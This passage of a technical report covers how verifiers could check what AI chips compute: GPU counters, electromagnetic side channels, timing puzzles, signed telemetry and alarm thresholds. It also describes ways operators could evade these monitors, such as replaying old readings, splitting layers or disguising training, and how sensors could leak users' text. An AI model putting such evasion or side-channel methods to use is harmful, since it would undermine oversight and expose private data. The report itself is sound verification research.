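The tests of minimum size cover several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on the H100 and two consumer GPUs, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080. Each run generates two tokens, one from prefill and one from decode. Wave uses only the decode step, which loads little besides the weights and the cache of earlier results, so its memory traffic reflects model size more directly.

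An operator could try to make a large model look small by splitting its layers into smaller multiplications. A verifier who examined one kernel at a time would then see narrower matrices, but the chip still has to load every weight it uses, so splitting barely changes the total loaded. Xu and colleagues recorded one unsplit model, three with every layer split, and ten with one to five layers split at random. All processed four sequences at once and had a width of 1,024, or about 12.6 million weights per layer, a sixteenth as many as a layer of Llama 2 7B. The splits were also random, whereas a white-box operator would look for the ones that cause the solver's largest errors.

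An operator could fake a minimum size without any splitting, by adding useless memory reads to a small model until its traffic matched that of a large one. However, memory traffic sets the speed of decode, so the operator would lose most of the time saved by serving the smaller model.

At the overhead that Rahman and Tajdari attribute to Wave, a token that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take 0.13 to 0.54 seconds. Profiling one token every minute would take up less than 1% of the server's time, but an operator who noticed each check could switch to the declared model until the check ended.

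### How production servers change the readings

The byte formula assumes that the verifier knows how the operator stores and runs the model. The table applies it to models of width 4,096, using the verifier's original assumption of three full matrices with two bytes per weight.

| What the chip does | Bytes loaded | Width the verifier calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Generates one token, as assumed | 100.7 million | 4,096 |
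| Generates one token for each of 64 users | 101.2 million | 4,107 |
| Processes a 4,096-token prompt | 134.2 million | 4,730 |
| Stores each weight in one byte | 50.3 million | 2,896 |
| Uses key and value matrices a quarter of the usual size | 50.3 million | 2,896 |
| Holds an eighth of each matrix | 12.6 million | 1,448 |

Batching hardly affects the result during decode, because the weights are read once for the whole batch. It affects operation counts much more. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's matrix library pads the input for small batches to 64 rows. Processing one user's token can therefore take as much arithmetic as processing tokens for 64 users. A verifier who divided the operation count by the number of real tokens would overestimate the matrix's size by a factor of up to 64.

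In this example, quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, produces the same reading as smaller key and value matrices, which Llama 3.1 8B uses. The verifier can distinguish the two by comparing kernels. The matrix that follows attention has d² weights in either design. Loading the query, key and value matrices takes three times as many bytes as loading that matrix if they are all full size, and one and a half times as many if the keys and values are smaller. This ratio does not depend on the number of bytes per weight, so the verifier has to find that number another way. The precision of the chip's arithmetic can be misleading, because some servers store weights in 4 or 8 bits and convert them to 16 before multiplying.

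Fused kernels combine several operations so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory. Fusing the query, key and value multiplications makes the architecture little harder to recover, since the total number of bytes stays the same. But an attention kernel such as FlashAttention-3 fuses different kinds of operation, and its counters record only their combined activity. Fusion also undermines the method of Hu and colleagues, which connects layers by finding data that one writes to memory and another reads back. Current software can also launch a long series of kernels with one command, so PCIe traffic may no longer show where each kernel begins.

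In a mixture-of-experts model, the bytes loaded for one token reflect only the experts that processed it. Total memory use is a better indicator of the model's full size, though it also includes users' caches.

Large models are also harder to recover because operators spread them over several chips. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of every matrix, the width estimated from one chip's counters is 1,448. If different GPUs hold different layers, each GPU's counters cover only its own layers. In both cases, the verifier needs counters from every chip and a description of how the operator divided the model. Traffic between the chips might provide an independent check. Chips that share a layer combine partial results containing d numbers per token, where d is the model's width, regardless of how many chips take part.

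Researchers have tested some of these conditions separately. Chaudhuri and colleagues added competing programs, and Xu and colleagues split layers. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* matched counters to kernels in vLLM, a widely used serving program, running a known model. None of these studies recovered the architecture of an unknown language model from a server that combined large batches, fused kernels, quantized weights and several chips.

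Checking a declared architecture is a more realistic task on such a server. If the operator declares the dimensions, number format, batch size and division among chips, the verifier can calculate the expected traffic for each kernel and compare it with the counters. To pass, a false declaration would have to match many readings at once, including the ratios between matrices. The check still depends on counters that the operator's own machines report, which is one reason to look for architectural information in a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

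## Recovering a network's architecture from electromagnetic emissions

Security researchers have reconstructed neural networks that they had no other access to, using either a magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable or an antenna across the room. Neither method depends on the operator's software. A verifier could use the same methods to check a declared model, but the operator would have good reason to worry about what else the sensors record.

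### How the current marks each layer

The magnetic field around a single long, straight wire has a strength of:

B = μ₀I / (2πr)

Here I is the current, r is the distance from the wire, and μ₀ is a physical constant. A current of 20 amps produces a field of 0.8 millitesla at a distance of 5 mm, about 16 times as strong as the Earth's. If the current drops to 5 amps, the field drops to 0.2 millitesla. A power cable also contains return wires, and farther from the cable their field cancels most of this one, so the sensor has to sit within millimetres of the cable.

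A GPU's current drops sharply for a moment whenever it moves from one operation to the next. Thousands of cores share a convolution, for example, and the activation that follows can't start until the last core has finished, so the others sit idle and draw less power. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used these drops to recover the architectures of image classifiers, with a $3 sensor read 47,000 times a second. The signal depended on the type of operation and the amount of data, but not noticeably on the values in the data.

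The method has three steps:

1. Label the readings. A neural network examines 128 readings at a time (2.7 milliseconds) and assigns each one to an operation, such as convolution, pooling or activation. A run of identical labels becomes one operation in the reconstructed network. Simple rules then remove implausible results, such as an activation that lasts longer than the convolution before it.
2. Estimate the dimensions. Larger layers take longer, so a second set of neural networks estimates each dimension from the length and shape of the signal. They also use the operation that follows, because its workload depends on how much data the layer passes on.
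3. Make the dimensions fit together. One layer's output has to match the next layer's input. The program searches for whole numbers xᵢ that satisfy such rules and minimize Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)², where xᵢ* are the first estimates. If those estimates give one layer 62 outputs and the next layer 66 inputs, the best shared value is 64.

Maia and colleagues trained the system on 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. On an NVIDIA Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. Convolutions made up three-quarters of the readings and were among the easiest operations to recognise. Rare or brief operations were much harder to recognise. For example, the F1 score for average pooling was 0.50.

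The system got the whole sequence of operations right for 40 of the 64 networks. The error rate, counted in corrections per operation as in the work of Hu and colleagues, averaged 11.8% across all 64, which implies an average of about 31% for the 24 networks with errors. For convolutional layers, 96% to 97% of the estimated dimensions were correct.

Maia and colleagues also trained some of the reconstructed networks and found that they classified images about as well as the originals. Similar accuracy is enough for someone stealing a model, but it doesn't show a verifier that the architecture was recovered exactly. The reconstructed AlexNet scored about 85% and the original 82%, so the reconstruction was probably not an exact copy.

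Electromagnetic recovery began on much simpler chips. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) recovered both the architecture and the weights of small networks running on microcontrollers. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) identified with 99% accuracy which of 15 known image classifiers was running on a small GPU for embedded devices.

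### From the power cable to the next room

A GPU also emits radio waves, which travel much further than the field around a cable. Its memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit a signal, and the strength of that signal changes as the chip reads and writes memory. The result resembles AM radio:

received signal = carrier × memory activity

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recorded this signal at 5 GHz with equipment that fits in a backpack. Their system cleans up the signal, reduces it to 10,000 readings a second, and then labels layers and estimates their dimensions, much as the cable method does. It recovers the architecture but not the weights.

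Collecting labelled radio recordings is slow, so Xiao and colleagues first trained the system on memory activity from NVIDIA's profiler, covering 2,300 architectures, then refined it with radio recordings of 260 more. On another 260 architectures, running on five consumer GPUs a metre away, the system labelled 97.6% of readings correctly and got 94.0% of dimensions right. Its predicted layer sequences had an average error rate of 14%, compared with 49% for Maia and colleagues' method on the same recordings.

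Each test architecture was new to the system, but its layer types and dimensions had appeared in training. The networks included transformers such as BERT. Xiao and colleagues also show signals from newer language models but do not report recovering their architectures.

They tested one system, trained on an RTX 3060 Ti with the PyTorch framework, under other conditions:

| Condition | Readings labelled correctly | Dimensions correct |
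|---|---|---|
| Clear view at close range | 97% | 88% |
| Concrete wall in between | 96% | 86% |
| Five metres away | 87% | 82% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer | 88% | 81% |
| Network runs in TensorFlow instead of PyTorch | 67% | 65% |
| Network runs on a newer GPU, the RTX 4060 Ti | 69% | 66% |

At seven metres, the share of correctly labelled readings fell to 42%. Within five metres, unfamiliar software or hardware reduced accuracy far more than distance or a wall did. A verifier therefore has an advantage over a spy, because it can require the operator to declare its chips and software and make its own recordings on the same set-up.

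### Recovering the weights

Weights are much harder to recover because the sensor has to detect the effect of individual numbers. The usual method is to guess a weight, predict how many bits inside the chip would flip during a known calculation if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with thousands of recordings. The correct guess should match best.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a GPU's tensor cores. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image classifier, using a probe directly above the chip of a small embedded GPU. This took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight on average, though combining several measurements of the same weight could reduce the number to about 10,000. The attack isolated one weight at a time by setting most inputs to zero. An attacker can't do that with a language model, because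 it converts each token into a fixed set of numbers before the first multiplication.

Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, with a pane of glass in between. The number of generated tokens was clearly visible. To recover weights, they assumed the attacker already knew the architecture and the seven neighbouring weights, then tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the true value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. The model has more than a billion weights, and they call the long-range attack a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

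### From one GPU to a full data hall

None of these experiments used a data-centre GPU, and none recovered a model that ran across several chips. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the chips but have not tried it. In a data hall, one antenna could pick up emissions from hundreds of GPUs at once. The GPUs' metal cabinets also block radio waves, and Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop long-range leakage altogether. An outsider with an antenna would probably learn very little about a frontier model.

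A verifier who can attach sensors inside the servers is in a better position. Maia and colleagues easily distinguished GPUs in one computer when their power cables were more than 7 mm apart, but many data-centre GPUs have no such cable.

The sampling rate is a further limit. An H100 generating text for one user with Llama 2 7B needs at least 120 microseconds to load a layer's weights. At the 10,000 readings a second that Xiao and colleagues used, that is about one reading per layer, which is too few to separate the operations inside it. If the chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a forward pass over 4,096 tokens takes about 4 milliseconds per layer. That allows about 40 readings, or about five if eight chips share the layer. The forward pass of training and long prefill are therefore easier to analyse than decoding.

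During training, the signal also contains the backward pass, which complicates recovering the architecture. Maia and colleagues recorded only inference. For training, they suggest picking out the forward passes and combining many of them, but they did not test this.

A language model repeats nearly the same layer dozens of times, so a verifier with one sensor per chip and a declared architecture to compare against might be able to confirm the number of layers and their approximate size. Nobody has demonstrated this at scale, and published methods fall well short of reconstructing an undeclared frontier model from its emissions.

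### What sensors can expose about users

Operators need to protect both the model's design and the text that users send and receive. Mixture-of-experts models put the text at particular risk because the experts chosen for each token depend on its meaning. The attacks in *MoEcho* tracked the experts through processor caches and GPU counters. They identified private details in synthetic health records with 99.8% success and reconstructed the model's responses with 92.8% success.

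*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) examines how much text an observer could recover from a perfect record of expert choices. It uses gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each layer for each token. There are 35,960 possible combinations, so each layer's choice carries up to 15.1 bits of information, and all 24 layers carry up to 363 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the total is at most 206 bits, because the model uses some combinations more than others. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

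The decoder recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages. Replacing some of the expert choices with random ones lowered accuracy but did not make the text unrecoverable. The experiment did not measure a physical signal, so it shows how damaging a record of expert choices would be but does not show that a power sensor can produce one.

The risk depends on how the operator distributes the model across GPUs. If each expert has its own GPU, a sensor on every GPU could show which experts are active at each moment. A busy server makes this harder, because it processes tokens from many users at once and each sensor would record only their combined effect.

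An electromagnetic probe can also pick up text from models without experts. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, while it ran a language model. They identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 mostly medical words the model was generating. But the computer had a slow processor and served one user, and the probe recorded 500 million readings a second, about 13,000 times the slowest rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp could still classify workloads.

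Slower readings can still leak information. Chaudhuri and colleagues needed only about seven readings a second to recognise known models, although Gargiulo and Kulp describe ordinary GPU telemetry as privacy-preserving. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size set of numbers. They used an A100's reported power to infer a user's age from later requests that contained nothing private. The attacker had to know the model, have labelled examples from other people, and send the same public requests repeatedly into the user's session. A verifier who only watches the chip could not send those requests, so the experiment is stronger evidence that telemetry can leak private information than that passive monitoring would.

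### Limiting what the verifier learns

The simplest protection is to give the verifier less data. The table shows how much data would leave the sensor for each five-second window under each option available to a system like Gargiulo and Kulp's.

| Option | Data per window | Can the verifier still classify the work? | Does it protect secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 50 million readings | Yes | No |
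| Lower sampling rate | About 190,000 readings | Yes, 95% accuracy | Untested, and doubtful for architecture |
| Features only | 30 numbers | Yes | Untested |
| Verdict only | Yes or no | Yes, if the device works | Untested, but leakage has a low ceiling |

Gargiulo and Kulp could still identify the workload type after cutting the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second. This cut should make it much harder to recover individual words or weights, but it is unlikely to hide the architecture, because Xiao and colleagues recovered architectures from 10,000 readings a second. To hide the architecture, the verifier would have to sample more slowly than that, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether workload type can be identified at rates below 38,000.

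A sealed device could calculate the classifier's 30 features and delete the recording. The features describe five seconds as a whole, so they do not contain the sequence of layers. But they include how fast the signal repeats, which could reveal the length of a training step. Researchers have not tested how much an expert could infer about a model or its users from the features.

If the device reports only whether a window looks like training, with one yes-or-no answer every five seconds, its answers can leak at most 17,280 bits a day (about 2 kilobytes), even if every answer encodes a secret. But the verifier then has no recording to examine when the device raises a false alarm.

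Operators could also hide the information at its source. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest spreading work evenly among experts, adding dummy computation and shielding the hardware, but leave the trade-offs to future work. Maia and colleagues tested extra background work and found that their system's accuracy fell below 50% when that work used 45% to 50% of the GPU. Such measures protect users, but they also give an operator a defensible reason to obscure the signal that the verifier needs. Filtering the data inside the verifier's sensor avoids that conflict if the operator trusts the sensor not to leak the operator's secrets and the verifier trusts it to report accurately.

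## Whether the verifier can trust the readings

An operator can mislead a detector by reshaping the workload, so that the sensor accurately records a signal that no longer looks like training. The operator can also falsify the readings, so that the verifier receives numbers that do not match what the chip did. The disguises in the earlier experiments all reshaped the workload, and most of them made training slower or less efficient. An operator who falsifies the readings can train almost as usual.

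Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no improvement to the classifier can catch an operator who is able to send the verifier false readings. Suppose an operator saves a GPU's NVML readings while it answers ordinary requests, then sends them to the verifier a week later while the same GPU trains a model. The saved readings really do come from inference, so an accurate classifier should label them as inference.

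### What a customer and an owner can change

A cloud customer normally controls only its own programs. An owner also controls the hardware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides a machine among customers.

An NVML power reading starts at a sensor on the circuit board. It passes through the GPU's firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip), the driver, the NVML library and a monitoring program before it crosses a network to the verifier. Anyone who controls one of these steps can change the reading or replace it with an old one.

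| Reading | Can a cloud customer falsify or replay it? | Can an owner? |
|---|---|---|
| NVML values and performance counters, through the provider's driver | No | Yes |
| The same values, through a driver that the customer runs | Yes | Yes |
| Total power from the server's management controller | No | Yes |
| Power from the verifier's own sealed meter | No | Only by defeating the seal or bringing in power by another route |

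Customers run the driver themselves under confidential computing and when a provider gives their virtual machine direct use of a whole GPU. The provider can then fall back on the server's total power, but that figure covers every chip in the server.

False readings are harder to sustain when the verifier has a second measurement. If eight GPUs in a server each draw 600 watts but report 300, the server uses 2,400 watts more than the readings account for, far more than an ordinary meter's error. Rahman and Tajdari, citing O'Gara and colleagues (2025), argue that if verifiers monitor the chip, the cluster and the building, an operator has to falsify all three sets of measurements at once. A replayed recording with the right average power would still pass a check on totals, so the verifier would also have to compare when the power rises and falls in both measurements.

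### Protecting telemetry inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold against an owner only if the hardware provides signed and fresh telemetry, a verified monitor, and a read path that the operator cannot tamper with.

The read path is the route from the sensor to the monitoring program. Rahman and Tajdari suggest reading the values in a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or through firmware that the chip has checked at start-up. This check, called secure boot, allows the chip to run only software that carries an approved signature.

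To sign its telemetry, the chip uses a secret key built into its hardware. To make sure the readings are fresh, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip returns:

readings, together with signature(key, nonce + readings)

If the operator alters a reading, the signature no longer matches. If the operator resends last week's readings, their signature matches last week's nonce instead of the new one.

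For the verified monitor, the chip sends a signed statement of which monitoring software is running, which is called attestation. Without attestation, an operator could install a classifier that labels every workload as inference.

An operator who can change a reading before the chip signs it can give the verifier a false reading with a valid signature. Signing is therefore of little use unless the path from measurement to signing is protected.

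Current chips have only some of these features. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 has secure boot, firmware attestation, and keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. But NVIDIA designed its performance counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Monfared and colleagues write that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 keeps no sealed log of its activity. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in a November 2026 paper on covert compute that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

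Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest option. Ansari considers this suitable for cooperative cloud providers but too weak against a hostile owner. For international agreements, Ansari prefers the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) that Petrie and colleagues (2025) proposed. In this design, a second processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip monitors all instructions and data that go in or out. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip. The second processor could count operations itself, so the verifier would not depend on the chip's own counters.

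Nobody has built a flexHEG that meets this standard, and the effect on the chip's speed is unknown. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that chips with them would take another 4 years to become widespread.

A determined owner could also attack the hardware physically. Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. A state with a specialist laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. The greater danger is a backdoor added during design or manufacture, because it would be in every chip. Ansari therefore recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which requires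 tampering to leave evidence they can find later.

A foreign verifier may also distrust the company that made the chip and its keys. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems with on-chip verification.

### Timing an untrusted GPU

In Monfared and colleagues' method, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer, and times how long it took, without using the chip's telemetry. If other work is using the same part of the chip, the answer comes late.

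| Puzzle | What the GPU has to do | What slows it down | GPU tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try random inputs until one works | Other use of the general-purpose cores and memory | T4 |
| Delay function | Work through a long chain of squarings | Other use of the general-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Other use of the tensor cores | H100 |
| Memory test | Read random data stored in its memory | Moving the data to make room for something else | H100 |

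The hash search resembles Bitcoin mining. The GPU tries inputs x until the hash H(x), a scrambled number calculated from x, falls below a target. If each try succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p tries on average, but it can finish much sooner by luck. The standard deviation of the solving times is about equal to their average, so the verifier needs about 100 puzzles to estimate that average to within 10%.

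The delay function takes luck out of the timing. The GPU starts with a number x and squares it T times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

For example, if x = 3 and N = 35, the first three results are 9, 11 and 16. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up the chain. Monfared and colleagues ran many chains at once. In the tests run alongside other work, each chain was about a million squarings long. The solving times varied far less than those of the hash search.

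In the matrix puzzle, each matrix has 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations. The verifier can check the result without repeating the work. To test whether C = AB, it picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. Five checks take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the multiplication, and a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

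For the memory test, the verifier first fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, it asks for a hash that the GPU can only calculate by reading the data. An operator who needs the space can move the data to the server's main memory, but the GPU then has to read it over the slower PCIe link:

extra delay ≈ amount of data / PCIe speed

With 60 GB of test data on an H100, the extra delay exceeded 350 milliseconds. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in the remaining memory and pushed out some of the test data, which visibly slowed the answers. Larger models also caused longer delays in the hash search and the matrix puzzle.

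These delays show that a GPU is busy, but not that it is training. All the competing work in the experiments was language-model inference. Training would slow the puzzles too, as would any other program that used the same parts of the chip. If the operator is allowed to serve a model on the GPU, a late answer is little evidence that it is training.

The puzzles are more useful when an operator has declared a chip idle, or when an agreement limits how much memory the chip may use. If test data fills 60 GB of an 80 GB H100, only 20 GB is free. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to fully fine-tune a model of about 1.25 billion parameters without using slower memory elsewhere.

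Monfared and colleagues do not report how often their method would miss hidden work or raise a false alarm. The hash search, delay function and matrix puzzle run continuously, so they use extra power and noticeably slow the GPU's other work. The memory test hardly affects speed but takes up memory that an honest operator might need.

The verifier also cannot be sure which GPU solved the puzzle. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences to identify the GPU model, but these do not distinguish one H100 from another. They accept that an undeclared H100 could solve the puzzle in place of a declared one, but this is a serious weakness for a verifier who needs to know what a particular chip is doing.

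### Installing and sealing the verifier's own sensors

A verifier that owns the sensor does not have to rely on the operator's software, but it can trust the readings only if the operator cannot interfere with the sensor. In the test of the signature check, Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the current probe. In the data-centre simulation, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that any tampering with the meter would leave evidence. Neither study included an attack on the sensor, so the reported detection rates apply only if the physical protection works.

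The verifier has to protect more than the sensor, because a genuine probe on the wrong cable gives accurate readings of the wrong chip. The verifier also has to seal the cable and the server and record which chip is inside. The link from the sensor to the verifier needs signatures and nonces, just as a chip's telemetry does. Technicians will sometimes break the seals to replace faulty parts, so someone from the verifier's side would have to watch the repair and fit a new seal.

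The verifier also has to measure every route by which power reaches the chips. For a single card, that includes the PCIe slot, which both current-probe experiments left out. For a whole building, the routes can include a second grid connection, generators and batteries.

A verifier can check the readings by comparing the main meter with the total from the meters behind it. In a 10-megawatt data centre, a 1% difference is 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s and their servers. Ordinary metering errors could therefore hide a small cluster, but not thousands of chips. The comparison would also miss chips that run on their own generator, so inspectors would have to trace the wiring.

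Baker and colleagues consider it a major advantage that verifiers could add external sensors to existing chips. But engineers still have to design tamper-proof server enclosures, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to circumvent both on-chip and off-chip methods until the research progresses substantially. Even with accurate readings, a signature check can give the wrong result if the operator trained a model while the verifier was making the reference recordings.

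### When the operator knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call white-box knowledge of their classifier a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The comparison fits a cloud provider or a national regulator, because either could keep its classifier secret.

In an agreement between rival states, neither state is likely to accept accusations based on a detector it cannot inspect, because the other could have designed it to raise false alarms or collect secrets. If both states inspect the detector before they sign, each knows exactly what it would have to evade, so white-box knowledge is the normal case.

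Much of the work on verification already assumes this kind of openness. Baker and colleagues describe monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the flexHEG's security processor so that the public can audit it. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator in their data-centre simulation knew the detector. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited other researchers to defeat it.

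Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a 6% detection rate for the best white-box disguise before they refitted it, and 43% to 87% afterwards. The 6% may be more relevant to an agreement between rivals, because if the verifier has to disclose every update, the operator can always adapt to the latest one.

The verifier then has to rely on disguises being burdensome even for an operator who knows everything. The most effective disguise in the data-centre simulation nearly doubled the computation. That might deter a company racing its competitors, but a state that badly wanted a prohibited model could decide to accept the extra computation.

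### Public methods with secret schedules

A verifier can publish its whole method but keep secret when and where it will check. Both sides would inspect the sensors, code and thresholds. The verifier would then choose the chips, times and stretches of recording at random, and keep changing the selection.

The operator might worry that the verifier will alter the schedule to harass it. To rule this out, the verifier could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the schedule in advance, which would not reveal the schedule. After the checks, the verifier would publish the schedule so the operator could confirm that it matched the fingerprint.

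Suppose hidden training takes up 10% of a chip's time, and the verifier checks 30 random moments. The chance that at least one check falls during training is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the detector recognises training in only 43% of such checks, the chance of catching it falls to:

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.43)³⁰ ≈ 73%

The second calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. An operator whose disguise fooled the detector every time would pass all 30 checks.

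How the verifier times its checks also matters. In the memory test, Monfared and colleagues wait a random time of up to 120 seconds between checks, with every length equally likely. The chance of a check in the next second is 1 in 120 just after the last one, but rises to 1 in 10 after 110 seconds without one. If the waiting times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 60 seconds, the chance would stay at about 1 in 60. Monfared and colleagues saw no practical advantage in this, but it would make the checks harder to predict for an operator who knew the rule.

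The operator must also be unable to react when a check begins. The operator's software can detect a request for NVML readings or the arrival of a puzzle. A current probe gives no warning, because it can record continuously and the verifier can choose afterwards which parts to analyse.

Secret schedules work best against disguises that depend on timing. One of Rahman and Tajdari's white-box disguises relied on knowing when the classifier's windows began and ended, so the verifier could defeat it by starting each window at a random time. Random timing helps much less against LoRA diluted with inference, because that disguise makes training hard to recognise in any window.

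## Setting the alarm threshold and following up an alarm

A detector can judge single windows well and still be useless as a monitor, because a data centre produces so many windows. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of permitted 30-second windows. One GPU produces 120 such windows an hour, so 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work would cause:

10,000 × 120 × 0.0306 ≈ 36,700 false flags an hour

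That is about ten every second. Now suppose that 1% of the 1.2 million windows contain training, and that the classifier catches 98.9% of those:

- correct flags: 12,000 × 0.989 ≈ 11,900
- false flags: 1,188,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 36,400
- share of flags that are correct: 11,900 / (11,900 + 36,400) ≈ 25%

When 1% of windows contain training, only about 25% of flags are correct, even though the classifier labels 97% of all windows correctly. The share of correct flags rises to 78% if 10% of windows contain training and falls to 3% if only 0.1% do. To raise it to 90% at the 1% rate, the verifier would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.11%, and the site would still produce 1,300 false flags an hour.

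### Regulators and cloud providers

The classifier gives each window a score between 0 and 1, and users can change the alarm threshold without refitting the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to choose a high one because its false alarms affect paying customers.

If missing a training window does harm M and a false flag does harm F, a window is worth flagging when the probability that it contains training exceeds F/(F + M). A regulator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false flag should flag any window with more than a 1% chance of being training, while a provider who considers a false flag four times as bad as a miss should flag only those above 80%.

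The classifier's score is not that probability. Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they fitted it, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of training only where half of all windows are training. Where 1% are, the odds shrink by a factor of 99:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.09, or a probability of about 8%

On this scale, the regulator's 1% corresponds to a score of 0.5, the usual default. The provider's 80% corresponds to 0.9975, so roughly 399 of the forest's 400 trees have to vote for training, and disguised training would rarely score that high.

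### Waiting for several flags

Even a regulator who tolerates false alarms cannot investigate ten a second. One remedy is to ignore isolated flags. Kimpson's signature check, for example, raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows. If the 3.06% error rate applied independently to each window, three or more errors would occur in about 0.027% of five-window groups. Each group of 30-second windows lasts two and a half minutes, so 10,000 GPUs would produce 240,000 groups and about 66 false alarms an hour.

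But errors are not random. Suppose instead that 306 of the 10,000 GPUs run a permitted program that the classifier always mistakes for training, and that it never errs on the others. The false-alarm rate is still 3.06%, but the rule removes none of the false alarms, and the 306 GPUs stay in alarm permanently. A real site would fall between these two cases. Servers that only process prompts could bring it close to the second case.

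Overlapping windows make errors cluster even more. Rahman and Tajdari's neighbouring windows share half their readings, and any brief event falls into five consecutive windows in Kimpson's setup, so a single disturbance could set off the alarm. Changing the alarm rule made little difference in Kimpson's test. The monitor caught all 188 training episodes and raised at most two alarms in half an hour of decode, with rules ranging from two flagged windows in three to five in five.

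Multiplying the error rates of single windows therefore gives far too low an estimate of the false alarm rate. The verifier has to run the whole monitor on permitted work and count the alarms. Kimpson also reports the share of time spent in alarm, because a count alone can mislead. The monitor that had no recordings of an idle chip raised only four alarms in 8.35 hours of idle time, but together they lasted almost the entire period.

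### Pooling the GPUs of one job

A verifier can also make one decision per job instead of one per GPU. If the 10,000 GPUs are running 100 jobs, decisions fall from 1.2 million an hour to 12,000. Even if pooling doesn't improve accuracy, false flags fall from 36,700 an hour to 367.

Accuracy should improve as well, but by less than the number of GPUs suggests. If two GPUs erred independently, the classifier would wrongly flag both at once only 0.09% of the time. GPUs that run the same program in step tend to be wrong together, so the true figure could be close to 3%. When the errors of any two GPUs have a correlation of ρ, averaging the results of n GPUs is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

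n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 GPUs and a correlation of just 0.1, the answer is about 10.

Pooling also requires the verifier to know which GPUs belong to a job. A cloud provider knows which customer rents each machine, but a foreign inspector has to rely on the operator's records or trace the network traffic. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state controlling a whole data centre could break a large workload into small ones that look innocent.

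### From a question to an inspection

An alarm that passes these filters is still only a reason to investigate, like an anomaly under nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA (2022)) notes that an anomaly in a seal or camera record does not necessarily mean that anyone removed material, since staff sometimes break a seal by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors ultimately resolve the anomaly by measuring the nuclear material.

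A finished computation leaves nothing to measure, so the verifier depends on records that the operator made before the alarm. The agreement therefore has to specify which records the operator must keep and for how long. The IAEA uses two surveillance measures where material is difficult to remeasure, and this also makes sense for chips. A second, different sensor could show whether the first had malfunctioned.

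Baker and colleagues propose responding to an alarm first with a request for clarification, and point to the permanent expert commissions that arms-control studies recommend for such questions. The operator might answer that it had installed new software or replaced a faulty chip. The verifier should reveal only what it must about the alarm, because the details could help an operator disguise a workload better.

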